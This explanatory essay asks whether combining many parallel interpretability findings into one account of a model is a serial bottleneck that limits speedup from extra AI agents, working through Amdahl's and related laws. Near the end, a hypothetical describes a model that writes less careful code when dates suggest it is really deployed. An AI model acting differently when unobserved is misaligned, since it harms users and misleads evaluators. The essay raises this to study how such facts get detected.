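# The serial synthesis bottleneck in interpretability: combining many parallel findings into one account of a model

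## From labelled parts to an understood model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what the internal parts of a trained model do and why the model produces its outputs. Engineers design a model's training but do not write the rules the model follows, so researchers have to recover those rules afterwards. For a long time they did this by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes work from 2015 and 2016 in which researchers inspected single units of early language networks and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

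AI agents, meaning language models that plan and run experiments with little supervision, have since taken over part of this work, and a laboratory can run many of them at once. The serial synthesis bottleneck is a possible limit on how much these extra agents can speed up the whole project. The work of describing a model's parts is easy to divide among agents, but the work of combining those descriptions into one account of how the model works may be harder to divide. If so, adding agents eventually stops making the project faster.

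### Neurons, features and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers as a long list of numbers. A neuron is a single unit in one of these layers, and its value on a given token is called its activation. The kind of text that produces high activations suggests what the neuron responds to. InfoQ (2023), a software news site, gives the example of a neuron described as finding "phrases related to community". Most neurons, however, are polysemantic, meaning that they activate in several unrelated contexts, and no short description covers all of them.

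Researchers therefore prefer to work with features. A feature is a direction or unit in a model's internal activity that responds to a recognisable kind of input or makes a recognisable kind of output more likely. It may involve many neurons. Anthropic found a feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese or Greek.

To find features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small second network. Its encoder rewrites the model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the original activations from that list, and training reduces the error in the rebuilt activations. Each entry in the list is one feature. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) worked with autoencoders for Google's Gemma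 2 9B. One of these autoencoders has about 131,000 features for a single layer, with fewer than 60 nonzero at a time.

A circuit is a set of connected internal components that together carry out one behaviour. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) uses a well-studied example, the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Some components retrieve the fact that Dallas is in Texas and feed others that retrieve the capital of Texas, and the model answers Austin.

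An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, drew one for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the model continued with "basketball". One path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that make any sport more likely as the next word. Another runs from the name to features for basketball, which raise the chance of "basketball" and lower that of "football". The strength of the arrow from a source feature s to a target feature t is

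A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection between the two. Both can change from prompt to prompt, so a graph holds only for the prompt that produced it. It is also large. After pruning, a graph often kept hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, and the researchers grouped features by hand into supernodes to make it readable.

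### How a feature gets its label

Automated labelling at scale goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) set GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. Most later pipelines follow the same plan. A program runs the model over a large body of text and collects the passages on which a given neuron or feature is most active. A language model, the explainer, reads these passages and writes a short description of what they share. A simulator (in OpenAI's case GPT-4 again) then receives the description without the activations and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token of a text. Finally the program compares the predicted activations p with the true activations a. The usual score is their Pearson correlation,

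r = cov(p, a) / (σₚ σₐ),

the covariance of the two divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the true values, and it is near 0 when the description is of no use for predicting anything.

OpenAI ran this on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 without anyone having to read the passages for each one. A little over 1,000 descriptions, about a third of one per cent, scored 0.8 or higher, and the great majority scored poorly. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did.

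Paulo and colleagues applied the procedure to millions of sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. They recorded activations over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they gave the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked. One feature was active in "will return to about its", "were forced to retreat" and a sentence about the term "regression". The explainer labelled it, roughly, as prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often a return or reversal. The team estimated that labelling a million features would cost $200.

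Simulating every token took too much compute at this scale, so they added scores that require less. In detection, a model is given the label and a whole passage and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones where the feature is active. Both scores are higher when the label helps distinguish active from inactive text, which matters more than predicting exact activation strengths when a feature is inactive on almost all text.

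A label can still mislead, depending largely on which passages the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the passages that activated a feature most strongly gave specific labels that didn't fit its weaker activations, while a wider sample sometimes gave labels too broad to mean much. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* makes the same complaint about the Golden Gate Bridge feature, saying that most of the time it is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

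The agents of 2026 address this weakness by testing labels against each other. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that keeps several candidate labels for a feature. For each candidate, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not, runs them through the model, scores the label on seven measures and revises it where it failed. One feature was first labelled "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", but the tests showed that informal French activated it. For another feature, labels about code and equations kept scoring as well as labels about technical and scientific writing, so the system reported the feature as polysemantic instead of choosing one.

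The headline result of that paper is weaker than it looks. A revised label beat the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet (on only 60 features). But each original competed against up to four revisions, and a random ranking of five labels would put a revision first 80% of the time. The French case is better evidence, because all four revisions outranked the original and agreed on what it lacked. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* also provides better evidence, finding that agents that refine their labels predict activations 7.7% more accurately than existing methods on features that are hard to interpret.

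Labelling is easy to split among agents, whatever the quality of the labels. To label a feature, an agent needs that feature's activations, the text and access to the model, but not the labels of other features. A thousand agents could label a million features, a thousand each, without communicating. The testing loop for each feature is sequential, since a revision has to wait for the test that prompted it, but agents can work on different features at the same time. With one agent per feature, labelling the whole set would take about as long as labelling the slowest feature.

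Separate agents may describe the same thing in different words, which is a small coordination problem. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) address it by having the explainer write labels in a fixed structured language, which made the labels more consistent without making them less accurate. The designers define that language once, before the agents start.

### What a complete list of labels leaves out

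Even if the agents labelled every feature correctly, the labels alone would not show how the model works. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". The list of labelled features would include ones for a number ending in 6, a number ending in 9, a number near 30, a sum ending in 5, a sum of about 92 and a sum of exactly 95. From that list, a reader could not tell, for example, whether the model carries digits as a schoolchild does or has memorised the answer.

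The attribution graph points to something else. One path works out the last digit and ignores the size of the numbers. A parallel path works out the rough size and ignores the last digit, and the two together single out 95. The researchers tested this by suppressing the features for "ends in 6". The model then answered 98: the tens digit survived and the last digit changed, as separate paths would lead one to expect. (They warn against reading much into the particular digit, because suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91 and not the 92 that the same reasoning would suggest.)

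OpenAI had noticed the problem in a simpler case in 2023. A neuron that activates on full stops could signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could add one to a count of sentences. The label "full stops" is correct either way, but the two roles have different downstream effects, which the 2023 method did not examine.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, headache and nausea, and had to name one further symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. A model could reach that answer by superficial association, or it could settle on a likely diagnosis and ask about a symptom that would confirm it. To tell which route the model took, one has to know which features activated which, not just which features were active. The attribution graph supported the route through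 a diagnosis.

All of these are local explanations, meaning that each describes one feature, component, circuit or prompt. The graph for 36+59 is also local, even though it connects many features. A global hypothesis is a testable claim about how a model works across many components or behaviours, which no single local explanation contains. An example is "This model does arithmetic by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit." This hypothesis could be wrong for subtraction or longer numbers even if every label and graph collected so far were correct.

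Researchers also cannot read such claims directly from the model's connections. Ameisen and colleagues computed weights between features that apply across all prompts, and found strong connections between features that are never active together, so those connections never affect the output. The connections were clear enough to follow when they looked only at addition, but across the full range of text they had to filter the weights by how often features activate together, a remedy they describe as imperfect.

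Some facts about a whole model are easy to get from labelled parts. Boggust and colleagues could measure how the complexity of features changes from layer to layer by doing little more than tallying their structured labels. Mechanisms are harder to work out from labels. Arora and colleagues list questions that remain open even for a single behaviour whose circuit is already known: what role each component plays, whether the steps amount to an algorithm that a person could follow, and whether the finding extends to other outputs. Their system automates part of this work, including the grouping into supernodes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) adds that equally valid explanations can differ in framing or level of abstraction, so two agents may return accounts that look incompatible when neither has made a mistake.

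### The argument in five premises

The work that is left once local explanations exist goes by the name of synthesis here. The argument for a bottleneck runs as follows.

1. Labelling, and local explanation generally, divides among agents, so more agents finish it sooner.
2. Synthesis remains. Someone must still form global hypotheses, choose what to investigate and reconcile explanations that conflict.
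3. Synthesis is serial: its duration does not fall when a project adds workers.
4. Synthesis needs research taste, the ability to judge, before the results are in, which questions, hypotheses and experiments will prove worth the effort.
5. More copies of a model, meaning instances with the same weights running at the same time, do not supply taste that one copy lacks.

Adding workers therefore cannot raise the total speedup (the time the project takes with one worker divided by the time it takes with many) above a fixed limit. Amdahl's law, a formula from parallel computing, gives that limit from the share of the work that cannot be split.

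This argument is a reconstruction. No single author is known to have made the whole argument for interpretability, and several of the people whose remarks support a premise would probably not accept the conclusion. The premise that synthesis remains has the most direct support from within the field. In a talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, the computer scientist Chenhao Tan said that by 2025 the bottleneck had shifted from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting them. But he proposes that another agent do the reviewing, so he evidently thinks the job can be automated.

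The closest support for the claim that synthesis is serial concerns AI research as a whole. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that extra researchers help only as far as they can divide the work, do it simultaneously and recombine the results. Some steps in experiments must wait for earlier ones, and researchers must learn from one another's findings before they can plan without duplication. He argues that better tools for coordinating agents would raise the resulting limit. The forum post *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* says more bluntly that the slowest step can hold up a complex process. *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, which is about interpretability, notes in passing that where parts of a project can run in parallel, only the longest serial subtask should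 count towards its duration.

The evidence on taste is thinner. *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research* lists "ideation and taste" among the things AI systems still fail at, but calls this hard to test and adds that it may not matter much for automated research overall. Trammell observes that copies of one model share biases, so a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Shared blind spots are a different problem from every copy having poor judgement to begin with. He also expects further training to eventually make teams of AI systems more varied than human teams.

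If synthesis is serial, the ceiling follows from the first three premises alone, and taste does not matter. The premises about taste and copies matter only if synthesis is partly divisible. A laboratory might then have a thousand copies each propose a global hypothesis and keep the best one. If a quick and reliable test can identify the best hypothesis, taste hardly matters, and *Prospects for Alignment Automation* bases its optimism on finding such tests. But if testing one hypothesis takes weeks, somebody has to judge which few to test, and a thousand copies with the same poor judgement would be likely to choose badly in the same way.

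The ceiling applies only to adding copies. The premises don't rule out a model that works faster or has better taste. Working twice as fast would halve the time the model's own serial steps take, and with better taste it would waste fewer of those steps.

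## Amdahl's law applied to an interpretability project

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued against machines with very many processors because some part of almost every program has to run in sequence, and that part takes as long on a thousand processors as on one. Adding workers to a project has limited benefit for the same reason.

Two quantities are enough to calculate the ceiling. N is the number of workers. The serial fraction, s, is the share of a project's one-worker time that serial steps take up. Let the whole project take one worker 1 unit of time. With N workers the serial steps still take s, while the rest, 1 − s, divides evenly and takes (1 − s)/N. The speedup is the old time divided by the new one:

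speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

As N grows, (1 − s)/N shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/s. A project that is 5% serial can never go more than 20 times faster.

### An invented project

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a laboratory wants labels for one million features, and each label takes one agent one minute, for a total of 16,667 hours. Suppose the synthesis then takes 500 hours and can't be divided among agents. A single agent working without a break would need 17,167 hours, almost two years, to do everything. The serial fraction is 500/17,167, or 2.9%, so adding agents can make the project at most about 34 times faster.

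| Agents | Labelling (hours) | Synthesis (hours) | Total (hours) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,667 | 500 | 17,167 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,667 | 500 | 2,167 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 167 | 500 | 667 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 500 | 517 | 33 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 500 | 502 | 34 |

Going from 100 agents to 1,000 saves 150 hours, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 saves only 15. If the laboratory instead kept its 1,000 agents and cut the synthesis to 250 hours, the project would take 267 hours, about 64 times faster than the one-agent run. Starting the synthesis while labels are still coming in would save at most the 17 hours that labelling takes with 1,000 agents.

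The cap is easy to misread because it is a ratio to the time one agent would take. Suppose a better tool cuts the time for each label from a minute to six seconds. The one-agent total falls to 2,167 hours, the serial fraction rises to 23%, and the cap drops from 34 to about 4. The project still can't finish in under 500 hours. The cap dropped only because the hypothetical one-agent run got shorter. For planning, the floor of 500 hours is more useful than the cap of 34.

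### Larger projects and Gustafson's law

In the 1980s many computer scientists took Amdahl's argument as a reason not to build machines with thousands of processors. Denning (1988), in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing*, recounts that Alan Karp of IBM offered $100 in 1986 to anyone with a practical program that ran more than 200 times faster on a parallel machine. Karp was in effect assuming that practical programs are at least half a per cent serial.

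Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl’s Law*, then reported speedups between 1,016 and 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. The programs simulated stress in a beam, surface waves and unstable fluid flow. His explanation was that people who get a bigger machine give it a bigger problem, such as the same beam on a finer grid. The parallel part of the work grows with the grid, while loading the program and reading and writing data take about as long as before. So he started from the run on the parallel machine, wrote s′ for the share of that run spent on serial work, and asked how long a single processor would need for the same enlarged problem:

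scaled speedup = s′ + (1 − s′)N.

Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argues that the two laws are identical and that the dispute came from misunderstanding them, even though Gustafson's formula has no cap on speedup and Amdahl's does. The invented project supports this. With 1,000 agents it runs for 517 hours, of which synthesis takes 500, so s′ is 96.8%. Gustafson's formula then gives a speedup of about 33, as does Amdahl's with s at 2.9%. The percentages differ because s′ is the 500 hours as a share of the parallel run, while s is the same hours as a share of the one-agent run.

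The same reading explains the Sandia results. Gustafson put the serial share of his programs at 0.4 to 0.8%, and his speedups fit his formula if that is a share of the parallel run time. As a share of the one-processor time, it is only four to eight millionths, and Amdahl's law allows the same speedups with a serial fraction that small.

That leaves a factual disagreement about whether serial work grows when the problem does. Suppose the laboratory now has ten million features to label and 10,000 agents. Labelling takes 17 hours again, and the outcome depends on the synthesis:

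| How synthesis grows with the number of features | Synthesis (hours) | Total (hours) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 500 | 517 | 324 |
| With the square root | 1,581 | 1,598 | 105 |
| In proportion | 5,000 | 5,017 | 34 |

The maximum speedup equals 1 plus the ratio of parallel work to serial work, so it rises with the size of the project whenever synthesis grows more slowly than labelling. Even in the most favourable case, though, the larger project takes as long as the small one did. The gain under Gustafson's law is an account of more features in the same time. A laboratory that needs to understand one particular model before a release date has a fixed task, and the serial work still sets the minimum time to complete it.

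Nobody appears to have measured which row fits interpretability, and Gustafson's timings are a poor guide. He offered his premise "as a first approximation" for tasks like program loading, which depend little on how fine the grid is. Synthesis works on the labels, so it is more likely to grow as the number of labels increases.

How fast the serial part grows probably depends largely on where the extra features come from. If the laboratory trains a larger sparse autoencoder on the same model, many of the new features may just divide old ones more finely. The model still adds numbers in the same way, so one hypothesis about addition can cover ten times as many features. If the features come from a larger model that can do more things, there are more mechanisms to explain, and it is more plausible that the serial part grows in proportion. Conflicts could make it grow faster, because ten times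 as many labels make a hundred times as many pairs that might disagree, although agents can divide the work of checking them. If agents can merge findings in stages, the serial part might grow only with the number of stages. A reasonable guess is a speedup between those in the top and bottom rows, which differ by a factor of nearly ten.

### When extra agents slow the project down

Both laws treat coordination as free. In practice agents wait for one another and spend time finding out what the others have done. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, adds a term for this in what he calls the Universal Scalability Law:

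speedup = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1)).

When b is zero, this is Amdahl's law, and a is the serial fraction. Gunther interprets a as contention, the time workers lose queueing for something they share, and b as coherency, the time it takes for workers' copies of the same information to become consistent. If workers do this by exchanging information in pairs, N workers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the coherency time rises roughly with the square of N.

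He derives the formula from a queue of broken machines waiting for a single repairman, a model that also fits agents reporting to a synthesiser well. If each agent labels features for 33 minutes and then needs one minute of the synthesiser's attention, one agent alone completes a report every 34 minutes. The synthesiser can take only one report a minute however many agents are working, so the group can never complete more than 34 times as many reports as one agent. Amdahl's law describes the worst case, in which all the agents report at the same moment. If they stagger their reports, fewer agents are needed to approach the cap, but the cap is still 34. The b term applies if each report takes longer to deal with when more are waiting, for instance because the synthesiser has to compare it with all the others.

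With b above zero the speedup has a peak, at

N = √((1 − a)/b),

and workers added beyond it make the project slower. Take a = 0.03, close to the invented project, and b = 0.0001. In that project a b of this size means that each extra agent adds about 1.7 hours of coordination to the total. The peak comes near 98 agents, with a speedup of about 20. At 1,000 agents the speedup is 7.6, slightly worse than with 10, and 10,000 agents would take longer than one agent working alone. Gunther compares this with Brooks's law, the software engineers' rule that adding people to a late project makes it later.

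Labelling alone should have a b close to zero, since the agents work independently. The danger is greater if a laboratory tries to shorten the synthesis by giving it to a large committee of agents who must all agree.

Experiments on teams of language models are consistent with this, though none involved interpretability. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares how long teams of different sizes took on the same tasks. Amdahl's law held as an upper bound on speedup. Teams gained almost no speed on highly serial tasks, and even on highly parallel tasks the speedup stayed significantly below the bound, which suggests that coordination also took time. *SPD-RAG* (2026) cites Kim and colleagues' tests of 180 agent system configurations, in which overhead grew faster than linearly.

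The size of b depends partly on who has to communicate with whom. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) proposes structured coordination to control this overhead. If agents report only to a coordinator, most pairwise exchanges disappear. But their reports then queue at the coordinator, so a may increase and offset some of the reduction in b.

A laboratory could measure both numbers. Turning Amdahl's formula around gives the serial fraction from an observed speedup S:

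s = (1/S − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N).

If coordination takes no time, this gives the same value for every team size. If the Universal Scalability Law holds, the value is a + bN, which rises with the number of agents. In the example above, it is 3.1% at 10 agents, 4.0% at 98 and 13% at 1,000. In *How to Quantify Scalability*, Gunther recommends at least six measurements for fitting his law. He also warns that no one can tell from the fitted numbers what to repair. A large b would show that agents were losing time keeping one another informed, but someone would still have to find out which exchanges were unnecessary.

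### Guessing the serial fraction

The example's conclusion depends almost entirely on the 500 hours of synthesis. With 50 hours the cap on speedup would be 334, and with 5,000 it would be about 4. No interpretability project seems to have published how its time was split between labelling and synthesis, and the split would vary because some goals need much less synthesis than others. Until somebody measures it, any cap calculated from Amdahl's formula will be a guess.

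The serial fraction may also change as agents get cheaper, because agents can do extra work in parallel that leaves less for the synthesiser. Suppose they spend ten more minutes on every feature, testing the label and looking for counterexamples, and this saves 100 hours of synthesis. With 1,000 agents the testing adds 167 hours, so it isn't worth doing. With 10,000 agents it adds 17 hours, and the project finishes 83 hours sooner. The first table, which showed little benefit from going from 1,000 agents to 10,000, assumed that synthesis took 500 hours whatever the agents did.

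Amdahl's law also assumes that one worker and a thousand workers produce the same output, which is true of processors running the same program but doubtful for agents. In the tests that *SPD-RAG* cites, independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for systems with a central coordinator. If something similar happens with labels, a large group of independent agents would finish the labelling quickly but leave more mistakes to correct, which would lengthen the serial step. Better labels would shorten it. The 500 hours therefore depend partly on how the agents did the labelling.

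### Thinking faster

Adding workers doesn't shorten a serial step, but using a faster worker does. This difference matters a great deal for AI systems, which can run at different speeds, but hardly at all for human teams, because people can't easily think faster.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) put a scenario to five researchers at leading AI companies in which 30 digital copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times faster than a human, giving 900 times as much cognitive labour. In the invented project, the effect of a 900-fold increase depends heavily on how much of it comes from faster agents rather than more agents. With 900 agents at ordinary speed, the project takes 519 hours, a speedup of 33. With 30 agents that each work 30 times faster, labelling takes 19 hours and synthesis takes 17, a speedup of about 488.

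Faster thinking doesn't shorten the time agents spend waiting for experiments to run. If that waiting takes 100 of the 500 hours, the 30 fast agents need 132 hours and the speedup drops to about 130. The people Forethought interviewed thought that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck, but they were discussing research to make AI more capable, which often means training new models. Compute is probably less of a bottleneck for interpretability, because suppressing a few features and rerunning a prompt takes far less of it than training a language model. Training a large sparse autoencoder takes more compute than suppressing features, and faster thinking wouldn't speed it up.

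The bottleneck argument is therefore consistent with synthesis becoming 30 times faster within a few years, if models run that much faster without getting worse at synthesis.

### Liang's novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers the closest thing to a formal theory of why some research work would stay serial. The model is about people who direct AI agents. A task consists of E decisions. A fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants, and the person has to specify those. The person also has to check the output, correct errors and divide up the task, and each of these costs a fixed amount per decision. Total human effort is then

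H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E,

where the three c's are the costs of verification, correction and decomposition. Better agents make the bracket smaller. As long as it is above zero, twice the task takes twice the human effort. Liang identifies ν with Amdahl's serial fraction and concludes that extra agents can't help with the novel part.

Applied to interpretability, this would put the project in the bottom row of the table of ten million features. Synthesis would grow in proportion to the number of features, and the cap would stay at 34 however large the project became. But the model assumes this proportionality, since every decision takes a fixed amount of effort and a constant share of decisions is novel. Liang acknowledges this and calls the sum "essentially bookkeeping". The paper's simulations assign a fixed effort to each novel decision and a smaller one to checking every decision,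 so total effort was almost bound to grow in proportion to the task, as it did. The simulations confirm the algebra, but Liang says that they do not "prove" the model.

The paper also compares the model with existing studies, mostly of programmers. In a trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks and were 19% slower when they could use AI tools from early 2025. Liang attributes the slowdown to the tasks being novel to the AI. That may be right, but the trial didn't measure novelty separately, so we can't use its result to distinguish this explanation from others.

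Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail because of learning during the task. If the share of decisions that are novel fell as 1/t as the work went on, the effort of specifying them would grow only with the logarithm of the task's length. Interpretability gives some reason to expect such a fall. A researcher who has found that a language model adds with one path for the rough size and another for the last digit has a good first guess about how it subtracts. How quickly such guesses stop working is unknown.

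There is a more serious problem with using the model to support the bottleneck. To connect with Amdahl's law, the novel work has to be serial. But when Liang goes on to model a team of n people, the formula for elapsed time divides the same human effort among them:

T(n) = cE/n + βn + γτn.

Here c is the human effort per decision, β is the overhead of keeping people's intentions consistent, τ is how much output each person's agents produce, and γ is the overhead of integrating that output. At the best team size, the elapsed time grows with the square root of the task's size. Under parameters Liang chose for illustration, the best team size for a task of 5,000 decisions falls from 100 people without AI to 18 people with agents that multiply each person's output by ten. So in this part of the paper, several people can finish sooner by sharing the novel decisions, though they have to coordinate.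 The model gives a reason to think that judgement still takes many hours in total, but much less reason to think that it has to happen one step at a time.

Liang supports the serial claim with a separate argument that each breakthrough depends on understanding the results of the previous one. This is plausible for some discoveries, but it is a claim about the history of science that the equations don't establish. Liang also accepts that an AI system thinking 100 times faster could fit a year of such breakthroughs into a few days.

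### The dispute over *AI 2027*

The forecast *AI 2027* estimates that AI systems will speed up AI research by factors that rise from 5 to 25, then 250 and eventually 2,000. The forum post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that gains this large need nearly every part of the work to go faster. In the comments, the post's author gives an example in which AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload. If AI is superb at 190 of them but no real help with the other 10, progress can be at most 100 times faster, because those 10 make up at least 1% of the work.

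*AI 2027* had already addressed a version of the objection. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed that up, Amdahl's law seems to allow no more than a doubling of the rate of progress. *AI 2027* answers that an AI that chose much better experiments could still more than double the rate by wasting fewer of them. This is a good point about Amdahl's law in general, since the formula takes the amount of work as given. The post replies that AI research involves many activities, and that good choices in one won't make up for every weakness in the others.

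Commenters objected that the AI researchers in the forecast are both 30 times more numerous and 30 times faster. Even if extra copies were useless for the 10 stubborn activities, each copy would still do them 30 times faster than a person, which would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000. One commenter argued that any remaining limit would have to come from compute. The post's author answered that speed doesn't help if the AI does the activity badly, as when many very fast agents choose poor experiments.

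In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the author withdrew the expectation that Amdahl's law would limit progress once each of the forecast's milestones had arrived, after learning that the forecast defines its AI researchers as good enough at every activity that might otherwise hold the work up. By definition, such a system has no bottleneck for Amdahl's law to describe, so the disagreement shifts to how long it will take to build one. The author still found the largest speedups hard to believe, and named progress on messy tasks without easily checked results as a remaining crux. Synthesis in interpretability looks like one of those tasks.

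The most useful exchange for interpretability considered the opposite case. A commenter imagined that 199 of the 200 activities take people one year each and the last takes 100 years. An AI that was half as good as people at the 199 and 100 times better at the last could finish everything in two years, provided the activities ran in parallel. The post's author, who was defending Amdahl's law, replied that human AI research isn't held up by one highly serial task and asked the commenter to name the activity, but nobody in the thread did.

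The same challenge applies to the synthesis argument, which identifies the serial work as "synthesis". That term covers several activities, and the 500 hours in the hypothetical project are serial only because the example assumes they are. If agents could divide half of those hours as easily as they divide the labelling, the minimum project time would fall to 250 hours and the maximum speedup would rise to about 69 times.

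## When the findings of parallel investigators can be merged

In the invented project, synthesis takes 500 hours no matter how many agents the laboratory has. Whether that assumption is fair depends on why extra agents wouldn't shorten synthesis. At least three reasons are possible, and they have different remedies.

### Why a job might resist division

A step may depend on the result of the one before it, as when researchers need a test result to revise a label. A laboratory with enough agents can still shorten a chain of dependent steps by guessing. If each result would lead to one of ten follow-up experiments, agents can run all ten before the result arrives and keep only the one they need. The number of experiments grows quickly, from 111 for three steps run at once to more than a billion for ten. Guessing also works only if someone can list the possible follow-ups in advance, which is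 easy if they consist of suppressing one of ten known features but hard if the next experiment depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

Another possibility is that a single reader has to do the merging, because noticing that two findings belong together requires having both in view. The reader could be a person, or an agent with all the relevant text in its context, which is the text a model can take into account at once. Adding a thousand readers who each see a thousandth of the material wouldn't help, but shorter reports or a model that can read more at once would.

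The work may also be divisible but delayed because a laboratory has only one person who can do it. If only the head of an interpretability team can tell a correct account from a plausible one, reports will queue for her review. A second person with the same skill would halve the queue, and many copies of an AI system with that skill could clear it. The reviewing bottleneck Chenhao Tan described is this kind of shortage, since he proposed giving the job to another agent.

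Synthesis is a lasting bottleneck only if its steps depend on one another, or if no single mind can take in the material and no group can combine it. A shortage of good judges supports only the weaker claim that synthesis is a bottleneck in laboratories as they are now.

### Work and span

Computer scientists use two numbers to describe how far a job divides. The work, T₁, is the total effort, measured as the time one worker would need for everything. The span, T∞, is the time taken by the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the one before. No number of workers can finish sooner than the span, so the greatest possible speedup is T₁/T∞. If N workers never stand idle while a step is ready to start, and coordination takes no time, the job's duration T(N) lies between two limits:

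max(T₁/N, T∞) ≤ T(N) ≤ T∞ + (T₁ − T∞)/N.

Amdahl's formula gives the upper limit on the speedup, with the span (the longest chain of dependent steps) as the serial part. Finding the span requires listing the steps and which ones must wait for others, whereas estimating a serial fraction can tempt one to guess how much of the project counts as synthesis.

Suppose 1,024 agents have each written a report on one part of a model, and an agent needs half an hour to merge two reports into one. Each merge reduces the number of reports by one, so combining them all takes 1,023 merges, or about 512 hours of work, close to the amount of synthesis in the invented project. A single agent that adds one report at a time to a running account needs all 512 hours. If many agents merge the reports in pairs instead, 512 reports are left after the first round, 256 after the second, and one after the tenth, so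 the span is five hours. With 1,000 agents, the whole project would then take about 22 hours instead of 517, and the speedup would be nearly 800 instead of 33.

That calculation assumes that every merge takes half an hour, which holds only if merged reports stay as short as the originals. The final report is then as long as one original but covers the findings of 1,024. If the agents drop nothing, the reports double in length each round. If merge time is also proportional to report length, the last merge takes 256 hours and the ten rounds together take about 512, as long as the single synthesiser took. In this example, staged merging saves time only because the agents discard information, so it matters a great deal what they discard.

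Checking reports for contradictions has a much shorter span (the time a task takes with unlimited agents) because each pair of reports can be compared independently. A thousand reports make 499,500 pairs. At one minute per pair, the check would take one agent 8,325 hours, a thousand agents a little over eight hours, and one agent per pair a minute.

Some contradictions, though, appear only when three or more findings are compared. One agent might report that component A is active only when B is, another that B is active only when C is, and a third that A was active while C was not. Any two of these findings are compatible, but all three can't be true. There are about 166 million sets of three among 1,000 reports, enough to occupy a thousand agents for almost four months at a minute per set. The span is still one minute, because all the sets can be checked at the same time. The delay comes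 from the amount of work, so adding agents shortens it.

### What a merge has to keep

Merging in stages is as good as reading everything together only if agents can combine the reports in any order and lose nothing that matters to the question. Write m(A) for the summary of a set of reports A. There has to be some rule ⊕ for combining summaries such that

m(A and B together) = m(A) ⊕ m(B)

however one splits the reports, and the final summary has to contain enough to answer the question.

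Counts meet this condition, since agents can count separately and add up the totals. That is why Boggust and colleagues could trace the complexity of features across a model's layers from a tally of labels. A maximum also meets it. Averages alone don't. For example, a mean score of 2 over ten transcripts and a mean of 8 over a thousand do not combine to 5. Agents can fix this by also passing on the number of transcripts, but somebody has to plan for them to record it before the merging starts.

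The condition fails when two details matter only together. Suppose one agent studies features for dates and mentions that one of them responds only to dates after the model's training ended. Another agent studies how the model writes code and mentions that an unlabelled feature slightly weakens the component that adds safety checks. Both agents have dozens of findings that look more important, so the first merge drops both details. If the two features are the same one, the model writes less careful code when the date suggests that it is in real use. This may be the most important fact about the model, but readers of the final report cannot recover it. The two reports could have been paired in the first round, before either detail was dropped, but with random pairing the chance of that is one in 1,023.

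Comparing the full reports in pairs before anyone summarises them partly solves the problem. In one of the 499,500 comparisons, an agent will see both details, though it may still miss the connection. An index of everything the agents found about each feature would take less work, as long as it identifies features by number and not by each agent's wording. Neither remedy helps much when the important fact is spread over five reports with no obvious term in common, because there are about eight trillion sets of five. Finding that fact would probably take a reader who can see all the reports at once, or one with a hypothesis good enough to pick out the right five.

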